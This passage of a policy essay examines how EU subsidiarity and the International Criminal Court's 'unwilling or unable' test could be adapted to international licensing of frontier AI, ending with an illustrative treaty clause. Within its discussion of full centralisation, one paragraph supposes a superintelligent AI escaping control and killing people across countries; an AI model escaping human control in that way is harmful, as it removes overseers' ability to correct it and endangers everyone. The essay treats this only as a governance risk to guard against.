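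Proportionality, a separate rule in Article 5(4), limits the content and form of EU action to what is necessary. For example, subsidiarity might support giving an international body some role in testing models, but proportionality would still rule out having that body take over all testing if common standards were enough.

### How national parliaments can object

Under *Protocol (No 2)* (2016) to the European Union's treaties, the Commission must consult widely before it proposes a law, unless the case is exceptionally urgent. The proposal should include a detailed statement, and the reasons for acting at Union level must be supported by qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators. National parliaments then have eight weeks to respond, and any parliament or chamber that thinks the proposal breaches subsidiarity can send a reasoned opinion explaining why.

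Each national parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54 across the 27 member states. If the objections represent a third of the votes (18), a "yellow card", the Commission must review the proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. A quarter (14) is enough for certain proposals on police and criminal justice. An "orange card" takes a majority (28) and exists only under the ordinary procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers legislate together. If the Commission keeps its proposal after an orange card, 55 percent of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can end it.

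National parliaments have shown three yellow cards and no orange card, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. The first, in 2012, concerned a proposal on the right to strike and take other collective action. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity but withdrew it because it was unlikely to win enough political support. The second, in 2013, concerned the creation of a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal, and 20 states went ahead with it in 2017 without the others. The third, in 2016, came from 14 parliamentary chambers in 11 countries and concerned new rules on workers whom employers post to another member state. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

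On this record, the cards have never forced the Commission to admit a breach, and its one withdrawal had a political explanation. Objections are also too scattered to reach the threshold. In 2024 the Commission received 14 reasoned opinions on 11 proposals, six of them from the Swedish parliament. The most contested proposal, on a common tax base for large companies, drew six votes. In 2025 no proposal drew more than two opinions, according to IPEX, the national parliaments' shared database. The European Parliament lists lack of time and opaque law-making among the possible reasons for the low numbers, and wants to extend the deadline for objections to 12 weeks.

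An AI treaty could copy the card system, but objections would be less likely to reach the one-third threshold. Every EU member gives up some power when the Union legislates, so a third of the parliaments may well have reason to object. Very few countries host frontier developers, so if a treaty moved licensing to an international body, most members would give up a power they had never needed and gain a say over foreign models. The United States and China would lose a power they could use, but they could not reach a third of the votes on their own. They would probably demand a veto before they signed.

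### What the Court of Justice reviews

Member states can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law for breach of subsidiarity, either for themselves or on behalf of their national parliaments. The legal scholars Miettinen and Tervo wrote that the Court had never annulled a measure on that ground, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The European Parliament counts two cases that arose from the national parliaments' warning system, and the Court found no breach in either.

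The leading judgments show why challengers lose. In 1996 the Court dismissed most of a British challenge to the directive limiting working hours. The judges reasoned that once legislators had decided to improve workers' health and safety through common minimum standards, Community-wide action necessarily followed. In the 2010 Vodafone case, mobile operators challenged an EU cap on roaming charges that applied to both the prices customers paid and those networks charged one another. The Court accepted that legislators could reasonably regard the two sets of prices as linked and regulate both. In 2015 Estonia complained that legislators had not considered its circumstances when they passed a directive on company accounts. The Court replied that subsidiarity does not depend on the situation of any one member state.

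The judges give legislators wide discretion in such matters and look for manifest errors. Their reasoning in the working time case is close to circular, because deciding to have common standards already implies setting them jointly.

In June 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, one of the advocates general who advise the Court's judges, called for a stricter test in the first subsidiarity action brought on behalf of a national parliament. A minority of members of the French National Assembly wanted the Court to annul an EU regulation that requires states under less migratory pressure to help the others, partly by relocating asylum seekers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), Ćapeta argued that a law may use harmonisation as a tool but should not have it as its goal, and that the Court should expect reasons specific to each law. She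 still found the reasons for this regulation sound and proposed dismissing the action. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

The Court has been stricter about proportionality. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that made lorries in international transport return to a base in their home country every eight weeks. Legislators had added the rule during negotiations and could not produce the basic facts behind it, so the judges did not have to decide whether it was proportionate. An AI treaty could apply this standard to subsidiarity, so that anyone who wanted to move a licensing task to an international body would have to produce facts showing that national regulators could not do it. Some of those facts would be hard to get, because few regulators have licensed any AI systems yet.

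### A class of tasks or a single failure

Estonia's defeat shows how much subsidiarity differs from complementarity. Under the ICC's rule, the Court of Justice would have considered only Estonia's own record. Under subsidiarity, a state with an excellent regulator loses a task along with every other state, because the decision depends on what states in general can do. A subsidiarity transfer also covers all future cases until the law changes, whereas the ICC decides each case separately, so Libya lost the case against Gaddafi but kept the one against Al-Senussi.

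This has a diplomatic advantage, since a government can accept the transfer without admitting that it has failed, but the rule helps little when a regulator mishandles one matter that the treaty left to it. In EU competition law, for example, national authorities share enforcement with the Commission, which can take over a case by opening its own proceedings. In October 2024 the EU's General Court considered a case that the Commission had taken over at the request of a national authority that had already started work. The judges found no breach of subsidiarity, because the Commission had used its power as the competition regulation allowed. An appeal was pending when the Commission reported on the ruling. Legislators had already settled who could take a case from whom, and subsidiarity added nothing. A licensing treaty would likewise need separate criteria for judging a single regulator,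 and complementarity is the more promising source.

### Subsidiarity outside the European Union

Subsidiarity is older than the European Union. In 1931 Pope Pius XI wrote that larger bodies should help smaller ones rather than take over what they can do for themselves. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal showed in a 1998 survey that theories of subsidiarity differ widely. Some mainly require the higher level to stay out, while others require it to step in when the lower level falls short, and they rest on different views of what government is for. A treaty that merely affirms subsidiarity, as the Trustless Computing Association's mission statement does, would therefore settle very little about when an international body may act.

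Follesdal later questioned versions of subsidiarity that protect states and overlook the people in them. This matters for AI licences because a badly licensed model may harm people in countries that had no say over the licence. A home state that is content with its own regulator has a strong claim to be left alone if only the interests of governments count, but a weaker one if the interests of everyone at risk count.

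Markus Jachtenfuchs and Nico Krisch applied the idea to international organisations in a 2016 article on subsidiarity in global governance. They treat it as a presumption in favour of the lower level that good reasons can overturn. Most international organisations have no parliament to vote on those reasons and no court as powerful as the EU's, so the presumption serves mainly to guide debate. An international AI body would probably be in the same position. The presumption would matter most during the negotiations, when those who wanted to move a task to the international level would have to explain why.

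### Five licensing tasks

AI licensing is too broad a subject for the subsidiarity test because it includes several tasks that might belong at different levels. Suppose the treaty aims to prevent frontier models from causing mass deaths or comparable damage outside the country that licensed them.

**Approval of training runs.** A national regulator can stop a run on its own territory but not one abroad. If it refuses a run while other countries approve theirs, its developers fall behind and its citizens are not much safer. States therefore cannot decide separately which runs need approval, and a common threshold would have clear added value. Someone must also keep the threshold up to date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability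 falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years and could fall below an unchanged threshold.

It is less clear who should approve each run. There are few runs, so an international office could handle the number. But the home state has legal authority over the company and the data centre, and easier access to both. If the state applies the common threshold honestly, it is doing the job sufficiently and keeps the power to approve runs.

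One competent laboratory can be enough for pre-release testing. A single country can run demanding evaluations, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute. Many countries cannot, but only those that host a frontier developer would have to. However, other governments may not trust the results of separate national tests. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes shared evaluation methods and mutual recognition of assessments, both voluntary. Shared methods would meet both conditions of the subsidiarity test. An international monopoly on testing would not, unless home states proved unable to recruit and keep skilled evaluators.

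Models whose developers publish the weights may be an exception. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can use them to run the model. Once they are public, other countries cannot keep the model out and the developer cannot withdraw it. The case for requiring international approval is therefore stronger for a decision to allow publication than for a decision to let a company offer the model on its own servers. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models, but thinks safety obligations for the most powerful systems should apply equally to open models.

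**Security of model weights.** Keeping unpublished weights secret mostly means guarding buildings, networks and staff. A thief can run a stolen model anywhere, so one careless country exposes all the others, which is a reason to think national action is insufficient. But a home state has strong reasons to stop rivals from stealing its best models, and it may care more about this than about careful testing. The added value of international action is also doubtful. If an international body held every developer's security plans, spies would target it, and governments would be reluctant to hand the plans over. A minimum standard and a duty to warn other countries after a theft would probably pass the test, but detailed international supervision would not.

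When a model is already doing damage, somebody has to cut off its access to computers within hours. The developer can do this, and so can the authorities where the computers are. An international body would be slower, so control of incident response should stay national. But the incident reports that New York and California require go to the state's own authorities, and may be of no use to a victim in another country. A common reporting format and one contact point for all governments would improve warnings abroad a good deal with little effort.

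Rules on how schools, employers or the police may use AI mostly affect the people who live under them, so neither condition is met. Stauffacher would leave such rules entirely to states, and compares the resulting variety to federalism. Article 5(3) also mentions regional and local government. In the United States, the same reasoning would leave many of these rules to states and cities.

For four of the five tasks, part of the work passes the test, usually setting a common rule or sharing information, while most of the daily work stays with national regulators. The EU's AI Act divides the work in a roughly similar way, with the Commission supervising developers of general-purpose models and national authorities supervising most uses. These answers depend on the aim chosen for the treaty. If it also aimed at fair competition between developers, differences in testing would matter much more,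 and the case for an international laboratory would be stronger.

### The argument for full centralisation

Some people would reject this division for the most dangerous systems. If a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than humans at every mental task) could escape control in any country and kill people in all of them, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful regulator in the world. National regulators would then fail the insufficiency condition even if most of them were good, and only an authority covering every country could do better. If the damage were irreversible, nobody could correct a bad decision afterwards, so it would make sense to take the decision away from national regulators before any of them made a mistake.

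Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement on these lines. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause with China, without wider enforcement, would last until the next closest competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, is far more than governments accept from other technologies.

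Their proposal goes beyond licensing. They do not believe a regulator or international standards body could issue an informed licence for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by authorities of the coalition of states behind the agreement, and smaller runs would need neither. Any group of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already on the market, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

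If the risk is as large as they think, their conclusion that coverage must be worldwide is hard to avoid. The treaty's word "sufficiently" leaves room for some failures, but not much when a single failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe. People who think the probability is far lower will accept more national failures to keep decisions at the national level. The subsidiarity test cannot settle that disagreement, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much risk people are prepared to accept.

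Even on Scher and colleagues' estimate of the risk, worldwide coverage does not require a world licensing office. A common ban could cover every country, with national authorities enforcing it and foreign inspectors checking compliance. Proportionality would favour this arrangement if it worked equally well. Their draft agreement already relies heavily on states. National intelligence and law enforcement agencies would find the existing chips, and the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently. An executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would govern the agreement. The two governments with the most developers to protect would therefore run the higher level, and its added value would last only as long as they agreed. They might also agree to ignore each other's breaches. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an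 agreement does not exist today, and propose to build up to it in stages.

Another drawback of full centralisation is that no other regulator can stop a dangerous run if the single international office approves it by mistake. A treaty could address this by requiring approval from both the home state and the international body, though developers would then have to satisfy two authorities.

### A network or a narrow core

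In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) doubt that a central body would do better. They call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to the technology. Because models change quickly and surprise even their developers, they expect no single government or body to have the capacity to keep up. They prefer what they call a network of networks, made up of national authorities, standards organisations, expert groups and alliances that overlap and sometimes duplicate each other's work. If one fails, others can carry on, and governments can compare approaches to see which succeed. They point out that the internet's infrastructure works without a central governing body.

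This is a good argument about learning, since several institutes testing the same model with different methods will probably find more than one institute would. The commentary's doubt that a central body would have enough expertise also seems reasonable. But the internet comparison fails when a regulator's job is to prevent harm. Data can take another route when part of a network fails, but if one country's regulator approves a dangerous model, the work of other regulators does not cancel the approval. Kerry and his co-authors accept that some of the experiments will fail, which is much more tolerable for rules on chatbots in schools than for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They also admit that the internet spread harmful information and needed security fixes afterwards.

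Stauffacher's position is between the two. He wants binding international rules for loss of control over the most advanced systems and for the misuse of AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. For less serious risks he wants voluntary technical cooperation, and he would leave everything else to national governments. He cites as a precedent banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system and left most other supervision to each country. He argues that avoiding a catastrophe that would harm every country does not seriously limit any country's development. He also insists that the rules come with access to the technology, because countries without frontier models will not accept a treaty that looks like an attempt to keep them out.

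This fits the five-task example better than full centralisation or a loose network. The banking precedent is limited, however, because the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which produced the standards for large banks, cannot bind states or withdraw a bank's licence. National supervisors apply what the two bodies agree. The precedent therefore supports common standards for a narrow class of companies, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would accept an international body that could override their decisions.

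The boundary of the core is also hard to apply. Stauffacher would include systems trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that have also demonstrated capabilities well beyond earlier models. That amount of computation is 100 to 1,000 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Stauffacher recommends regular reviews by a UN scientific panel because computing power is becoming a less reliable sign of capability. But a model can demonstrate capabilities only after training, so under this definition the binding rules could cover its release but not the decision to train it, unless the amount of computation alone were enough to require approval.

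## Turning "unwilling or unable" into a test for AI licences

A treaty could adapt the International Criminal Court's test, set out in *Rome Statute Art. 17*, to judge a regulator that mishandles a task left to it. Drafters would have to change almost every line to make the test fit permissions instead of prosecutions. A state that failed the adapted test would receive a finding of failure, a formal decision that it had been inactive, unwilling or unable in a particular matter.

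Airline safety already has a similar test. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), the European Commission keeps a list of airlines that may not fly in the EU. One reason for listing an airline is a lack of "ability and/or willingness" among the authorities that oversee it at home. The signs include poor cooperation when another government raises a safety concern, and too little capacity to enforce the standards of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The Commission can therefore judge a foreign licensing authority before a crash happens. Listing an airline keeps it out of the EU but leaves its foreign licence in force, whereas an override would let the international body displace the national licensing decision.

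### What counts as a case

Once the ICC has a suspect, it defines a case by that person and their alleged conduct. A licensing treaty could define a case by a training run, a model, a developer or the regulator's whole record.

The European Union's airline rules allow the widest of these. Depending on the merits, the Commission can list a single airline or every airline that one country has certified. That makes sense when an authority oversees dozens of airlines and inspectors may find the same fault in many of them. A frontier AI regulator might have handled only three or four applications, so its record would consist largely of the decision in dispute. Governments would also resist such a broad test. *The principle of complementarity in practice*, an expert paper that the ICC Prosecutor received in 2003, recalls that some states negotiating the Rome Statute feared scrutiny of their entire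 legal systems. The experts accepted that a general pattern, such as scripted trials, could support an inference about the case at hand, but warned against judging the system as a whole. A treaty on AI could likewise treat a regulator's past decisions as evidence about the disputed one, without judging the regulator as a whole.

Treating each developer as a single case would suit charters like those Jayapal has proposed. But if the national regulator handled one model badly, everything the company makes would be open to intervention, including models the regulator had examined properly.

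Updates make it hard to use the model as the unit, though it otherwise seems the natural choice. Neither regulators nor the international body could keep up if every update opened a new case, but if no update did, a developer could obtain a licence for a weak version and then strengthen it. OpenAI's blueprint for US federal law, published in June and discussed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), would require clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, but it does not supply them.

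The test would probably work best if applied to one licensing decision at a time, on whether a named developer may carry out a described training run or put a described model to a described use. "Use" should include use inside the company, since OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach. The court's same-case rule carries over quite well. A regulator that had tested whether a model could help make biological weapons, but had ignored cyberattacks, could not claim to have reviewed the cyber risk. Permission to offer a model on the developer's own servers would not cover publishing its weights, which is a different use with different risks.

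### Inaction when there is no licensing law

The ICC can take up a case when a state has done nothing, without examining the state's motives. If a treaty copied this rule, nearly every country would be in default on the day it took effect, because very few have anything like a licence for frontier AI. Most also have no frontier developer to license. The twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have none, and they face models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. The duty to act should therefore fall only on a developer's home state.

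The remaining countries matter most. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a comparison of legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that the American provision for voluntary access before release expressly disclaims any licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. If the United States joined the treaty without changing its law, it would be inactive over every American frontier model at once. No American government would sign on those terms, because the international body would become responsible for licensing most of the world's leading developers before it had licensed anything.

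A treaty could soften this by judging a national procedure by what it can do, whatever its name. The ICC accepts an ordinary murder charge in place of a charge for an international crime, and the treaty could similarly accept any procedure in which a public authority examines the model beforehand and can stop it. That would include a veto within a fixed period but not a voluntary review.

When a model is approved only because a deadline has expired, a treaty should count that as inaction, since nobody has decided anything. For example, OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before a model's release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode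 is automatic permission" and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Drafters could also allow a transition period. Two years would be modest, given how long the SAFE AI Act would take to come into effect. But the treaty would offer little protection during those years, which is a serious drawback if capabilities keep rising at their present rate. Alternatively, a state could leave licensing to the international body. The ICC's experts foresaw such arrangements for countries that openly accepted they were not investigating, for example because of a conflict. A small country with one frontier developer might prefer this to recruiting its own evaluators.

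An ignored licence application only holds the developer back, so "inaction" should mean that the developer is free to go ahead and no authority able to stop it has looked at the model.

### Shielding, delay and independence

Of the three forms of unwillingness in Article 17, only one survives translation more or less intact.

The nearest equivalent of shielding a suspect is granting a licence to spare a developer from scrutiny. Purpose is an awkward test here because governments have ordinary reasons to want a model approved, including jobs, tax revenue and defence. The ICC's experts treated a common purpose between suspects and the authorities handling their case as circumstantial evidence of a sham. A home state and its leading developer will nearly always have a common purpose, so applying the same reasoning to licences would make almost every approval suspicious.

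It would be better to ask what officials did. The experts' list of warning signs includes written instructions, reprisals against diligent investigators, special procedures for particular suspects and unusual leniency. All of these have counterparts in licensing. For example, a ministry may tell the regulator to approve an application, an evaluator may lose her post after an unfavourable report, or one company may get a fast track that no other applicant has. If a treaty relied on such acts, the international body would not have to prove a motive, which the ICC has rarely managed to do.

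Delay can protect a suspect in a criminal case, but in licensing it keeps the model off the market, so the equivalent danger is haste. The experts listed "uncharacteristic hastiness" as a possible sign that a state wants to whitewash a crime quickly. To judge delay, they suggested comparing a case with the usual time for cases of similar complexity in the same country. New AI regulators have no usual time, so for some years haste would have to mean that the regulator skipped tests, and a short review would be a hint that it might have done so.

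Delay in the original sense still matters after approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended repeating the risk assessment and updating the safeguards whenever significant new information about a released model came to light. A regulator that learns of a serious new danger and lets the reassessment drag on while millions of people use the model protects the developer much as a stalled prosecution protects a suspect.

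The independence test changes least when applied to AI licences. Under Article 17, bias doesn't count if it is consistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice, and AI regulators badly need a similar allowance. Khan points out that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, because the expertise barely exists anywhere else, and that this makes a revolving door almost unavoidable. If past employment or close contact with industry were enough for a finding of failure, the best-staffed regulators would be the most likely to fail. A treaty could instead require evidence that the connection affected the decision, for instance that the regulator accepted the developer's own test results and left out the tests that former colleagues had found inconvenient.

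### Too few staff, no access, no legal power

Article 17's condition that a judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable would be useless for AI licensing if read literally, because no country capable of hosting a frontier developer is likely to meet it. But the ICC's experts interpreted "unavailable" more broadly. Their list of relevant facts includes a lack of access, adequate legislation or necessary personnel, which are the three ways an AI regulator is most likely to fall short.

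Staff numbers alone don't show whether a regulator is able to assess applications, because the number it needs depends on its workload. Eight good evaluators might manage one application a year, but forty might be too few for a dozen. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but thinks the budget is less of a constraint than the shortage of specialists, whom industry can pay more, and the cost of secure computing facilities. The treaty would do better to list the assessments a regulator must complete and leave staffing to the regulator.

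The list cannot demand proof that a model is safe, because no regulator could supply it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, reports that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. It quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If "able" meant able to establish safety, every regulator would be unable and the international body would take every case, although it would be no more able to establish safety than they were. A fairer standard is what a competent evaluator can do at the time. That standard will rise, and someone other than the international body's staff should set it, because otherwise the body would be judging national regulators against itself.

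A regulator may lack adequate access because the law gives it no right to examine the model, or because the developer shows it only a limited version with every safeguard switched on. Either way, it knows little about what the model can do. A lack of legal power to act on results, which Schwab and colleagues found in almost every evaluation body, needs a separate rule. If another national authority can act on the evaluators' results, the state as a whole is able; if none can, the case already counts as inaction.

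The inability part of the test is easier to apply to licences than to prosecutions. A suspect goes free if the courts cannot try him, but a regulator that cannot assess a model can refuse the licence, which leaves nobody outside the country worse off. Inability should therefore count only if the regulator approved the model anyway. A regulator could also borrow evaluators from another country or from the international body, as prosecutors in some countries have accepted help from the ICC, and it would then no longer be unable. A government that neither refused the licence nor borrowed evaluators would find it hard to blame a lack of resources.

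### Which models are serious enough

The ICC must turn away a case that is "not of sufficient gravity". A licensing treaty needs a similar filter, or the international body would spend its time on models that threaten nobody abroad. Unlike the ICC, which assesses the gravity of past crimes, the body would have to assess the gravity of harm that might happen.

Training compute is the usual first filter, but the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The choice of threshold also determines which countries are covered. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold of 10²⁶ to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and on estimated compute both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it. At that threshold, neither country would have to answer to an international body for its best-known AI company.

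A capability test could correct the compute figure. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model failing a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon. Capability tests are therefore better for exempting models from the system than for bringing them into it. A treaty might presume that any model above the compute threshold is serious enough, and let the home state rebut this with test results.

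The threshold for international override should be lower for irreversible decisions, above all the publication of model weights. Current rules offer little guidance on this. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither California's incident-reporting rules nor the EU's provide a way to escalate a matter because its harm is irreversible.

### Reviewing the process or the result

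The hardest choice is whether the international body may review the merits of a licensing decision or only the process behind it. For national prosecutions, the ICC's experts firmly favoured judging the process. They rejected a test under which a state would be unwilling if no reasonable court could have acquitted the suspect. Their main reason was that judges who made that finding at a preliminary stage would undermine the presumption of innocence in their own later trial. Nobody is on trial in a licensing decision, so drafters would need other reasons to limit review to process.

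The limits of safety testing are a reason to restrict when an international body can overturn a national licence. Since tests cannot certify a model as safe, two competent regulators can look at the same results and disagree, often about how much risk to accept. An international body that could overturn any licence it thought wrong would be imposing its own tolerance for risk on the home state. Developers would treat national licences as provisional and take their arguments to the international body, while national regulators would learn to guess its opinion or refer difficult cases to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reduced regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination, and these changes in behaviour would bring it about.

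Some proposals accept those drawbacks and do without an "unwilling or unable" test. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body can pause a training run when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, whether or not any national authority has made a mistake. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of AI safety institutes authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

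Reviewing only the process would also teach regulators to produce thick files. They could run every required test, record alarming results, approve the model and still be safe from correction. The experts' list of warning signs offers a partial remedy, since it includes findings "irreconcilable with the evidence tendered". If the file points so clearly to refusal that no competent regulator could have approved the model, the international body may reasonably conclude that the review was a formality. EU law goes further for products on the market. *The Law of Stop* lists a provision of the AI Act on systems that comply with the rules but still present a risk. That provision lets authorities deal with a dangerous product without accusing anyone of negligence. At the international level, it would let the international body overrule the home state on the merits.

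### An illustrative clause

The clause below is illustrative, and no treaty contains it. It follows the choices above that seem most defensible. Under it, the international body would examine one decision at a time, judge conduct rather than motive, and review only the process, with a narrow exception.

1. The international body may make a finding of failure only about a particular training run, or a particular use or publication of a model, that exceeds the thresholds in Annex A. The home state may show that the model could not cause mass deaths or comparable damage abroad.
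2. A home state is *inactive* if the developer is legally free to proceed and no national authority with power to stop it has reviewed, or is reviewing, the same matter. The expiry of a deadline is not a review.
3. A home state is *unwilling* if it allows the developer to proceed and (a) an authority with no responsibility for assessing safety directed that result; (b) the regulator left out or cut short an assessment in Annex B without a good technical reason; (c) a lack of independence materially affected the decision; or (d) the regulator has failed without good reason to reassess the model after serious new evidence.
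4. A home state is *unable* if it allows the developer to proceed although its regulator lacked the staff, access or legal powers to complete the assessments in Annex B, and did not obtain them from elsewhere.
5. The international body may not make a finding merely because it would have decided differently. It may do so if no competent regulator could have approved on the evidence in the file.
6. A refusal of permission is never a ground for a finding. A finding lapses when the home state completes a review that meets Annex B.

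The test depends mostly on Annex B. The annex could start from the minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed: a thorough assessment of dangerous capabilities and of how well people can control the model, scrutiny by outside experts, and rules that tie the conditions of release to the results. Each standard would need much more detail before anyone could say that a regulator had left it out. American experience with cyber incidents is discouraging. Congress passed a reporting law in 2022, and Khan observes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

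Annex B omits the word "genuinely", which is central to the test in Article 17. The ICC's experts recorded that several delegations had rejected "effectively" because they feared the court would hold them to a perfectionist standard, and "genuinely" was the compromise. Home states would raise the same fear about Annex B and might well insist on restoring the word.

### A licence granted in eleven days

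Suppose Annex A sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer asks its home regulator for permission to release a model trained with three times that amount, and the regulator grants it eleven days later.

The speed of the review proves nothing on its own. Eleven days seem short for a new model compared with the 30 days of the voluntary American review, but they might be ample for a slightly altered version of a model that the regulator already knew well. The relevant evidence is what happened during those eleven days.

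In one example, the ministry of the economy tells the regulator to grant a licence when its evaluators have finished only half their tests. Under Article 17 as it stands, an accuser would have to show that the ministry meant to shield the company, and the ministry would reply that it wanted the jobs. Under the clause, the instruction is enough to establish a failure, provided that the ministry has no responsibility for assessing safety. A government could give the ministry that responsibility on paper, but it would still fail under paragraph 3(b) because the assessment stopped halfway for no technical reason. There is no failure if a minister lawfully takes all such decisions, waits for the complete assessment and approves the model for stated reasons, even if the evaluators wanted a refusal.

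The evaluators themselves may have been willing. The ICC's experts noted that unwillingness in one branch of government can create inability in another. The clause applies the test to the state as a whole, so there is no need to choose between the two.

The regulator's four staff had no access to the model. They read the developer's safety report, found it persuasive and approved the release. Nobody interfered, and the country's institutions work normally, so Article 17's requirement of collapse is far from met. Under the clause, the regulator would still be found unable, because it allowed the release without completing the assessments. Four people would have been enough if they had borrowed a testing team from abroad and obtained proper access. If they had refused the licence or told the developer to wait, there could be no finding at all. A government will accept this finding more easily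 than the previous one, because it involves no accusation of bad faith and money can partly fix the problem.

**The regulator tested thoroughly, but the international body disagrees with its conclusion.** In this case, eleven days were enough because the evaluators had followed the model throughout its training, as Belfield expects domestic regimes to require. They found that the model gave a trained biologist some help with dangerous work and judged the safeguards sufficient. The international body's experts think a determined user could get round the safeguards. The licence stands under paragraph 5. If the international body had the power to review the result, it could overturn it, and the regulator's months of work would be only advisory.

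The clause is weakest in this case. If the international experts are right, a dangerous model goes on sale even though all the paperwork is in order. Paragraph 3(d) would require the regulator to look again if someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards, but that protects people only if the demonstration comes before the misuse.

**No licensing law exists.** There is then no licence to grant, so suppose instead that the developer gave the model to a government laboratory for voluntary tests, received a friendly letter on the eleventh day and released it. The state is inactive, however good the tests were, because no authority could have stopped the release. This is harsh on a laboratory that may have done better work than the licensing office in the second variant. It could also make governments less willing to start with voluntary testing, since they would get no credit for it. A transition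 period would help, and so would letting the state rely on the laboratory's results once it had a licensing law. But if careful voluntary tests counted as action indefinitely, a government would never have to give itself the power to block a release.

### The objection that the test waits for failure

If a state fails to prosecute, the ICC can still do so years later. The victims have already been harmed, whichever court hears the case. A licence is meant to prevent harm, so critics can fairly say that an international body that must wait for a regulator to fail will act too late. Schwab and colleagues see the same weakness in existing AI rules. The prohibitions they mapped address what an actor does with a system nearly four times more often than what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

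Pearce faces less of this problem because he writes about a moratorium. A company that trains a model above a legal cap has broken the rule, and an authority can ask what the company's home state did about it. Under a licensing system, though, a company may cause trouble even after doing everything its regulator required.

The best reply is that a regulator can fail before any disaster occurs. A regulator that approves a model without testing it has failed as soon as it signs, before anyone is harmed, and the clause refers throughout to how the regulator handled the matter. The European Union's airline rules show that such a test can work. The Commission may act before a fatal accident, on the basis of inspection reports, an inadequate plan for correcting faults or a foreign authority's failure to cooperate.

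This answers the objection when the regulator is careless, under pressure or short of means. It does not help when a conscientious regulator fails to discover what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues give reasons to expect such failures, since dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A test of the regulator's process cannot catch an error that no process available at the time would have revealed. An international body with the power to review the result would catch the error only if it knew something the regulator did not.

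The airline comparison also makes the argument look stronger than it is for AI. Aviation authorities share detailed standards and an audit programme under the International Civil Aviation Organization, so a defective review is fairly easy to recognise. AI evaluators still disagree about what a good review contains. Until they agree, the international body could establish crude failures, such as a missing test or a ministerial order, with some confidence, but it would have a much weaker basis for calling a completed test inadequate.

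## Who decides that a national regulator has failed

The illustrative clause lets the international body find that a national regulator has failed, but it does not specify who within the body decides. Even evidence that a minister ordered the regulator to approve a model is of little use if the people judging it do not want to find a failure. The treaty could give the decision to the body's own staff, a council of member states, a panel of regulators from other countries, or independent judges. If it named nobody, each state would judge the others for itself. Governments have tried all of these arrangements in other fields.

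### Fellow regulators

Regulators from other countries know the work and can tell an unlucky decision from a careless one. The European Union relies on them in banking, where the European Banking Authority (EBA) checks that national supervisors do their job properly but does not supervise banks itself. Under Article 17 of its founding regulation, summarised in the EBA's *Breach of Union Law*, the EBA can investigate a supervisor that may have broken EU law and recommend remedies if it finds a breach.

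The EBA's *Decision of the European Banking Authority adopting Rules of Procedure* (2016) sets out the steps:

1. A national supervisor, the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission or the EBA's stakeholder group asks for an investigation. The chairperson can also start one without such a request, and may take account of complaints from anybody else.
2. The chairperson makes preliminary enquiries and decides whether to go ahead. A repeated or systemic breach counts in favour. It counts against if a peer review would be more suitable, or if the rule in question is not a "clear and unconditional obligation". The alternate chairperson has five working days to object, but an objection only obliges the chairperson to reconsider.
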